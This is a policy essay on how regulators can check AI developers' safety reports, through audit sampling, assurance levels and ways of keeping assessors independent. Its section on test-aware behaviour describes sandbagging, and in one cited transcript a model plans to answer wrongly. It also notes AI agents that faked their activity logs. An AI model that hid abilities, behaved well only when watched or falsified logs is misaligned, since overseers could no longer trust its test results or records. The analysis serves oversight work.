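Judging developers only by the number of incidents they report penalizes those that search more thoroughly. Suppose two companies each have 50 breakouts in a year. One reviews all its runs, finds 40 and publishes them. The other checks a small sample, finds five and publishes those. The first company's record looks eight times worse, though the company was more diligent and no less safe. OpenAI's long list in 2026 comes partly from its retrospective review, which OpenAI says covered "billions" of runs. The regulator should record how many runs a developer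 searched, and how, next to the number of incidents it found.

Recent months will also look better than they were, because incidents can take time to come out. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. The Medicare break-in took 97 days to become public. If every incident took that long, a record compiled on 1 December would contain nothing that happened after 26 August, and the developer would seem to have improved in the autumn even if nothing had changed. Regulators can avoid most of this error by comparing developers over the same older period and adding incidents that come out late to the month in which they happened.

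If two separate searches cover the same period, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer's review finds 30 incidents and outside researchers find 12, of which six are also on the developer's list. The developer has found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at 60:

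estimated total = developer's finds × outsiders' finds / finds in both

The two searches together have found 36 different incidents, so about 24 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but both will tend to find the most noticeable incidents, such as those with an obvious victim. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Neither search can find an incident that left no trace outside the company and appears only in logs that nobody has reviewed.

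The method needs the developer's full list, including incidents it hasn't published. If OpenAI gave California only the 27 public incidents, any others it knew about would look like incidents its monitoring had missed. The state wouldn't be able to tell how good OpenAI was at finding its own breakouts or how willing it was to report them.

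## Choosing which claims to check, and how

It can take months or years to learn whether past reports were right, but a regulator may have to act on a new one within weeks. The regulator can check some of the new report's claims directly, though each check takes money, time and specialist staff. Economists call this problem costly verification, where one side knows a fact and the other can establish it only by paying for an audit.

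### Checking the reports that a developer would fake

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money from an investor. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless somebody pays for an audit. The firm would like to understate its earnings and pay the investor less. If audits can't be random, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the firm says it earned too little to make that payment. An ordinary loan works much the same way, with bankruptcy as the audit. If the firm owes 100 and pays it, the lender doesn't need to know whether the project earned 110 or 500.

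An AI developer gains by reporting that its models pose little danger, so a regulator should spend most of its checks on reassuring reports. When a developer reports that a model is above the danger threshold, the regulator can usually act without checking the claim, unless the developer profits from the warning.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) models a tax collector who doesn't know how wealthy each taxpayer is. The collector sets a tax and a chance of audit for each level of reported wealth, and decides what the taxpayer owes after an audit. In the most efficient schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report. Applied to AI, this would mean that regulators check reports of "well below the threshold" most often, reports of "just below" less often, and reports of "above" never.

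The audits in these schemes are usually random. Townsend also found that random checks can work better than a fixed rule. The possibility of a check can be enough to deter a false report, so the regulator avoids the expense of checking every report. The probability needed depends on the penalty.

The tax collector in Border and Sobel's model also gives a rebate to taxpayers whose reports prove true, so honest taxpayers prefer to be audited. A regulator could similarly offer a developer whose claims pass a random check a faster review of its next release. Both theories assume that an audit always reveals the truth, but AI tests don't always do so.

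Some reassuring claims matter much more than others. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) models somebody who must decide whether to go ahead with a project after hearing from several people with an interest in the outcome. The best rule in this model is to check a person's claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the decision would be different without it. In the running example, the regulator would hold a model back if it estimated more than a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. If the claim that testers gave the model the same tools as a real hacker were false, the test result would mean very little, and the estimate might rise above 25%. A false claim about the languages the model supports wouldn't bring the estimate close to that.

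### Why the regulator must commit to checking

If the threat of a random check keeps every developer truthful, a regulator that pays for a check will find nothing wrong. Once a report arrives, the regulator is tempted to skip the check and save the money, and developers that expect this have no reason to stay truthful. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) makes this point about a regulator that relies on a single informed reporter. In its model, reporting is truthful only if the regulator commits in advance to how often it will audit and can collect the fines.

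Border and Sobel's collector has a further reason to back out of a check, because it would owe an honest taxpayer a rebate. They assume the collector can commit itself but don't explain how. In practice, a legislature could fix a minimum number of checks a year, or a regulator could publish its own target and set aside money that it can spend only on checks. The regulator should also report how many checks it carried out, so developers can see that the threat is real.

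### Sampling claims at random

Suppose a report makes 40 claims that somebody could check, and four of them are false. If the regulator checks 10 at random, it will miss all four only if they are among the 30 it leaves unchecked. The chance of that is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 30%

so the regulator has a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. The table shows how this changes with the number of checks and the number of false claims.

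| False claims among the 40 | Chance of finding one with 5 checks | With 10 checks | With 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 99.8% |

Sampling works well against a developer that misstates many things, but it often misses a single lie. If all 10 checks find nothing false, the regulator can rule out only a report with 10 or more false claims, at the usual 5% standard. The figures also assume that checking a false claim always exposes it. If a check exposes a false claim only 70% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the four falls from 70% to 55%.

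The regulator can do better by concentrating on decisive claims. Suppose 15 of the 40 claims are decisive and reassuring, and all four false claims are among them. Ten checks within this group would find at least one false claim 99.6% of the time. But a developer that knew the regulator would check only this group could put its false claims among the other 25. If the regulator instead checks seven of the 15 and three of the 25, its chance of finding at least one false claim is 95% when they are all in the first group and 42% when they are all in the second.

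The regulator should draw its sample of claims after the developer has filed the report, so that the developer can't prepare only the claims it knows somebody will check. The regulator also has to decide what counts as a claim. "We take security seriously" doesn't count, because no evidence could show it to be false. If a 100-page report contains only six checkable claims, the regulator should ask for a more specific report before it checks anything.

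### What would confirm each kind of claim

Different claims need different evidence, and checking some requires far more access to the company than checking others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of access an auditor might need, from public documents to the model's weights. The table applies this list to five claims a safety report might make.

| Claim in the report | How to check it | Access needed |
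|---|---|---|
| "The model scored below our threshold for cyberattacks" | Rerun the test, or part of it | The released model, a version without safeguards, the test questions and the scoring rules |
| "We ran every test in our framework" | Read the logs and compare them with the framework | Test logs and records of computing use |
| "The safety team can delay a release" | Interview staff separately and look for a case in which it did | Staff in several departments, minutes and approval emails |
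| "Our filters block requests for help with weapons" | Try to get past the filters, then switch them off to see what they were stopping | A model whose safeguards the tester can turn on and off |
| "We trained no other model of this size" | Account for the company's computing power and watch training as it happens | Continuous records from its data centres |

The version without safeguards matters in the first row because a model that refuses dangerous requests can appear to lack dangerous abilities. Someone who stole the weights or got around the safeguards could still use those abilities.

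Rerunning a test confirms that the developer reported its result correctly, but not that the test was hard enough to find the danger, so the tester should also add its own questions. The regulator can also use logs to find tests that the developer ran but didn't mention. But agents faked parts of their own activity logs in the attack on Hugging Face, so the regulator should prefer logs that the model couldn't change.

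Interviews are cheap and can show whether staff follow the procedures in the report. A regulator could ask three people separately who made the final decision to release the model, and on what evidence. If they name three different people, staff probably don't follow the procedure. Claims about training are the hardest to check, because an auditor has to establish that something did not happen. The auditor needs to know how the company used all its computing power, since an undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained computing time.

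A check can also be accurate and still mislead the regulator, if it covers only part of what the company does. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- An auditor examines the company's best-known model and misses a riskier one that only staff or a few customers use.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter.
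- Each component is safe in isolation, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as a series of harmless-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the weights are not. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards.

A regulator can guard against the first two by asking for a list of every version in use and making sure that the tester examined the same version, with the same settings, that customers have.

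### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an audit can establish. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. The costs below are their own estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
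| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, detailed logs and any decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
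| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might say that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, they could say that the company's computing records ruled out a large undisclosed training run.

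The audit level matters to a regulator that suspects a developer of misleading it. Level 1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so they can find a serious mistake but probably not a lie. Level 2 auditors can catch a developer that published only its favourable results, as long as the missing results fall within their sample, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors could expect to detect most concealment only at level 3.

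In January 2026, auditors could do level 1 audits, and Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of the year with enough investment. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from such a rule, but a regulator can use the scale without accepting the recommendation. When a developer says that an outside body has audited its model, the regulator should ask which level the audit reached.

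### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A model's weights could be worth a great deal to a rival or a hostile government, and each extra person with access adds another way for them to be stolen. Privacy law restricts who can look at some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor that works for several developers might also pass one company's ideas to another.

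Before a merger, companies often let a "clean team" examine confidential files, whose members must stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work in the same way, on the developer's premises or on computers it monitors. Each auditor could be given access to only part of the company, and anyone who leaked information would face legal liability and professional sanctions.

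In a secure test environment, the auditor can query the model without being able to copy it, and the developer can't see the auditor's questions and train its next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried out software from the nonprofit OpenMined that runs these tests inside a sealed-off part of a chip, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

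These arrangements reduce the risks but don't remove them, so a regulator should ask for the least access that would settle the question. Checking most claims in a typical report doesn't require handling the model's weights. For example, to find out whether the safety team can delay a release, an auditor needs to interview staff and read meeting minutes. A developer would find it hard to argue that letting one person read those minutes in a locked room would endanger national security.

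### What a clean test adds

In the running example, the regulator has confirmed four earlier admissions by the developer, and a new "safe" report has lowered its estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 6.8%. Now an outside tester examines the model. The test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the new estimate is

(0.068 × 0.3) / (0.068 × 0.3 + 0.932) = 2.1%

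The 0.3 is the chance that the test misses a dangerous model. The table shows the result for other tests and other starting estimates.

| Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Starting from 20% (no report) | Starting from 11% (report, unknown record) | Starting from 6.8% (report, good record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

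Without reading any report, a regulator could lower its estimate from 20% to 7.0% with one fairly good test, about the same reduction as it gets from this developer's report and record together. A weak test reassures much less, so the regulator needs a rough idea of how often the test misses the dangerous ability. Testers can estimate this by running the test on models that already have the ability, including some they have trained to have it.

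A second test helps only if it can catch models that the first one missed. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, a clean result from a second test with a 70% detection rate lowers the estimate from 2.1% to about 0.7%. If both tests use similar questions and miss the same models, the estimate stays at 2.1%.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If this one flagged 5% of safe models, a positive result would raise the estimate from 6.8% to 51%. That is well above the 25% at which the regulator would hold the model back, but far from proof. The developer should therefore have the chance to use a different test to show that the alarm was false.

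The example also gives a rough value for the test. Releasing a dangerous model brings society $125 million in benefits and a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster, for an expected loss of $375 million. The test would stop 70% of the 6.8% of models that are dangerous, so it saves about $18 million per model on average, many times the estimated cost of a level 1 or level 2 audit.

Delay can cost far more than the audit itself. If releasing three months earlier is worth $125 million, each week of waiting costs about $9.6 million, and a test that held up every release for two weeks would cost more than it saved. Testers should therefore start while the developer is still preparing the release. A longer delay is worthwhile when the regulator has more doubt. At an estimate of 20%, the same test saves $52.5 million on average, which justifies a delay of about five weeks.

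### When a model behaves differently in a test

A developer can run a good test, report the result honestly and still be wrong, because the model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. A model might do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow its instructions only while somebody appears to be checking. Because the developer isn't lying in these cases, neither its good record nor a heavy penalty for lying helps.

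*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with an AI coding assistant. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code once in use. It runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, passing every test would cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

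If the assistant can recognise every test, it will behave well in all of them whether or not it is misaligned. The estimate then stays at 50%, no matter how many tests the company runs.

The result can be nearly as discouraging even if the assistant can't tell a test from real work. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at the rate that maximizes the expected amount of it in the 10,000 tasks after release, given the risk that a test exposes the assistant first. That rate is about one task in 1,000. The assistant would then pass all the tests 37% of the time, and a clean result would lower the estimated chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

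A system doesn't need intentions or awareness for this to happen. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent them from copying themselves quickly, but measured copying rates only during test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues also reproduce an early example from a language model. Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test and had read documents saying that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, but then concluded that the situation looked like a test of ethics and submitted correct answers. One transcript can't show how often this happens, and models have become much more capable since.

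In the running example, suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do. The test then catches 35% of dangerous models instead of 70%, and a clean result lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 6.8% to 4.5% instead of 2.1%. A regulator that didn't know some models were hiding their abilities would use the 2.1% figure, which is less than half the correct one.

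Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by copying tasks from real use, including their untidiness. They can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it had been hiding. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can look for signs that it recognised the test. A regulator should ask the developer whether it looked for such signs, and how the model's behaviour in tests compares with records of its use by customers.

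### What happens when nobody is measuring

People and organisations also behave differently when they know somebody is measuring. American air pollution rules provide unusually good evidence of this. To save money, many monitoring stations record particulate pollution only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. A county that exceeds the legal limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal road funding.

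Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate daily particle pollution around these stations, whether or not they were recording. Neither the weather nor the economy should follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between recording and non-recording days probably reflects the monitoring schedule.

Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. There was no gap at stations that recorded every day, and the gap around a station that recorded every sixth day disappeared once the station closed.

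Local governments may have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to cut back on polluting activities. Zou found that the gap came mainly from brief reductions on monitored days rather than from factories moving their pollution to other days.

Monitoring every six days cost about $21,000 a year per station, against $41,000 for daily monitoring. Zou calculated that the six-day schedule saved about $12 million a year nationwide. The agency considered random dates but chose a fixed cycle because it was easier to administer. An AI regulator that announces its tests months in advance would be making the same choice, and the pollution results suggest that the distortion would be greatest for models close to a threshold.

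Some local governments seem to have gone further and switched monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether gaps in the data coincided with days when officials had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on such days. Across more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator that receives an AI developer's monitoring records should likewise ask when monitoring was off and what the models were doing at the time.

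Volkswagen built the deception into its diesel cars, with software that detected an official emissions test and temporarily switched the engine to a cleaner mode. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW that the researchers also tested mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone didn't explain the difference. Zou cites the study as a rare case in which researchers could compare independent measurements with official ones.

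These percentages don't carry over to AI. But in all three cases, researchers found a problem that the official measurements alone would not have revealed, whether by using a satellite, checking records of official forecasts, or driving the cars. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a road test is for an outsider to take, without warning, a random sample of what a model does in real use, with private details removed.

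### What public bodies can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, but only with developers' consent. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes' tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had little more access than an ordinary customer. A few developers had let government institutes see more, including internal documents and a model's written reasoning. The institutes can ask for such access again, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse.

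The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's answers are insufficient or when it is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

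The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so they have been little used. The Office's investigation into OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion could become an early test. If OpenAI's answers to formal demands are inadequate, the Commission will have grounds to examine the models directly.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want to be confident that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. California's Office of Emergency Services can't order a test, so for now the state's officials have to rely on requests and on what anyone can learn from the public product.

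That still leaves some useful checks. The official can ask a university laboratory to rerun the developer's published tests on the released model, using an ordinary customer account. They can also pick 10 claims at random from the report and ask the developer for the evidence behind each. If the developer refuses without giving a good reason, that refusal is informative. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need must say so in their published opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw a similar adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without adequate justification.

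## Choosing outside assessors and keeping them independent

Few regulators have the staff to check a safety report themselves, so outside assessors will do much of the checking. If the developer chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor has an incentive to find the model safe.

### Why a paid assessor wants to please

Legislators often ban fees that depend on the result, but the assessor still wants the developer to hire it again. If auditing one developer earns the assessor a profit of $200,000 a year, keeping that client is worth $1.8 million at a discount factor of 0.9. The assessor would lose the client by writing an unfavourable report.

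Suppose the assessor has five such clients and would lose its licence, and therefore all five clients, if it were caught passing a dangerous model. An honest report leaves it with four clients, worth $7.2 million, while a false one leaves it with five, worth $9 million, unless it is caught. Honesty therefore pays only if the chance of being caught is at least 20%. With two clients, the chance would have to be at least 50%, and with one client it would have to be 100%. Frontier AI has few developers, so a specialist assessor will have few clients.

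Credit ratings show the same pressure. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

In the running example, a clean result from a test that catches 70% of dangerous models lowered the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 6.8% to 2.1%. If half of all assessors pass every model, the test catches only 35% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to 4.5%, the same as when half of the dangerous models hid their abilities. The test's value to society also halves, from about $18 million per model to $9 million.

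That calculation assumes that developers pick assessors at random, but a developer with a dangerous model will look for a lenient assessor. In the example, opportunists send all the false "safe" reports. If they always find lenient assessors, the test catches none of those reports and the estimate stays at 6.8%.

### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make assessors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to have a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent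 the readings to the regulator.

The rules were strict. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review because it didn't trust them.

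The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically 10 days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
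- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

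Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit, and the pollution levels they reported were 50 to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same auditors therefore reported more truthfully when their incentives changed.

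About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cut back. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator hadn't been ready to act on them.

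The plants received all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no backchecks, and an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

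If similar reforms cut the share of lenient AI assessors by 80%, from a half to a tenth, the 70% test would perform like a 63% test. A clean result would then lower the regulator's estimate to 2.6%, close to the 2.1% it would reach if every assessor were honest. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has tried such reforms on AI assessors.

Two differences would make the Gujarat system harder to copy for AI. A second team can check a factory audit by measuring the same outlet with standard equipment, but two honest teams can test the same AI model and get different results. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and random assignment achieves little when only two or three firms are qualified. A regulator could partly solve the first problem by giving assessors a model that it knows has a dangerous ability, without telling them, and seeing whether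 they find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

### Boeing's delegated certification

In American aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a unit of Boeing employees to check designs against the safety rules on its behalf, because the FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft and Boeing's engineers know the designs best. But Boeing pays these employees and controls their careers.

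The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. A 2020 congressional investigation highlighted a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing work delegated by the FAA reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

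Delegation wasn't the only cause. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one pilot who was charged. An independent certification unit might not have prevented that deception, but the FAA would have had a better chance of noticing how much the software had changed if it had kept more of the work itself.

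After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the members of such units and to give them advisers within the agency. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's safety team should likewise make sure the team can contact it without the company's permission. The regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to recognise when a change to a model calls for a new assessment.

### Annual audits in Illinois

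From 1 January 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that no payment may depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer must show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents.

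Done well, such an audit would catch a developer that skipped tests it had promised to run. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have checked whether the company assigned GPT-6 Astra a loss-of-control tier, which outsiders could only guess. Developers also can't opt out of it, as they can with voluntary schemes.

The main objection is that the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, and the law largely requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that set a lax danger threshold could pass every year. Lawyers also disagree about the audit's scope. Latham & Watkins say it covers compliance with the Act in general, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks.

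The developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. DLA Piper points out that the state receives only a redacted report and has no explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

Before the bill passed, the technology industry group NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for such audits. This matters because the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. However,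 few firms would train auditors before anyone had to hire them, and the law allows about 18 months to prepare.

### Verifiers and registered auditors in California

California has chosen a voluntary system, in which no developer has to hire an outside verifier. Under SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also requires procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

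A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove offenders from the register.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

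The best argument for California's approach is that a verifier has more to lose if the state can withdraw its designation. For an assessor with five clients, as in the example, the threat of losing all its business can outweigh the wish to keep one customer.

Developers may not want a strict verifier, or any verifier. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an early version of the bill, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient verifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it, so developers have less to gain from certification.

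The state will also learn little about particular developers from the verifiers. Each verifier must send the state an annual report on its own methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require the report to include its findings about any company. California's November recommendations would fill this gap by having licensed testers give the state their unredacted findings.

Other governments are considering similar systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot with up to five approved verifiers. It also describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these schemes. Its statement that SB 813 failed is true only of the version with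 legal protection for developers.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who work inside a company could watch models during training and internal use, when an annual auditor would normally be absent. They could also notice if the company relaxed a safeguard the week after a test. In the Hugging Face case, someone with access to the agents' logs might have recognised the attack before the victim reported it.

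The main objection is that the company can withdraw its invitation. Evaluators may also come to share the staff's views after working with them for months. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others which suggests that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A regulator should therefore ask to see the agreement between the company and the evaluators, and check who can remove an evaluator and whether evaluators can speak to the regulator or publish their findings without the company's consent.

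An assessor can depend on a developer even without charging it a fee. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME. That amount is within the estimated cost range of a whole level 1 audit. The work took six days instead of the planned two. If OpenAI had refused more credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or read less of the evidence.

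METR also depended on OpenAI's technology. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' 70,000-plus messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that its output was deceptive or misleading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

OpenAI provided METR with the access, the computing and the tool, and limited the inquiry's scope. This doesn't show that METR was lenient, and its finding that agents had faked their logs reflected badly on OpenAI. A regulator could reduce such dependence by paying for the computing itself and having a different company's model read a sample of the same logs.

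### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for income. They can also combine their findings with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which a private auditor might not be allowed to see.

The European Commission can draw on outside expertise without letting developers choose the experts. The European Union appointed 60 experts in June 2026 to the scientific panel that can warn the Commission about dangerous models, The Next Web reports. This helps answer the usual objection that governments lack expertise, which the Institute for Law & AI gives as one reason some people prefer private verifiers.

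Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that buys a developer's models for its armed forces, or wants that developer to beat foreign rivals, may not welcome a bad result. Government testing is more credible if the testers can publish their findings without a minister's approval. The American and British institutes still depend on the developer's consent.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

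The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers because an insurer can lose its own money if it misjudges a dangerous model. Insurers would therefore have a reason to examine a developer carefully before covering it.

A regulator could also use the premium to infer how likely the insurer thinks it is that a model is dangerous. In the running example, a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If a policy would pay out $1 billion, a premium of $3.4 million before overheads and profit implies a 6.8% chance that the model is dangerous. If the premium fell to about $1 million after a test, the implied chance would be about 2%. An insurer that sets its price too low stands to lose money, so its estimate is more credible than a developer's assurance.

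However, the insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay. Suppose it could buy the 70% test for $1 million and refuse to cover any model that failed. The test would pay for itself only if the policy covered more than about $420 million. A $10 billion disaster could also bankrupt the insurer, which limits how much it stands to lose.

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base prices, and some may prefer not to cover them at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests about excluding AI risks. Compulsory insurance would need a high minimum cover and a regulator that checked whether insurers could pay.

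### Rewarding auditors who find nothing

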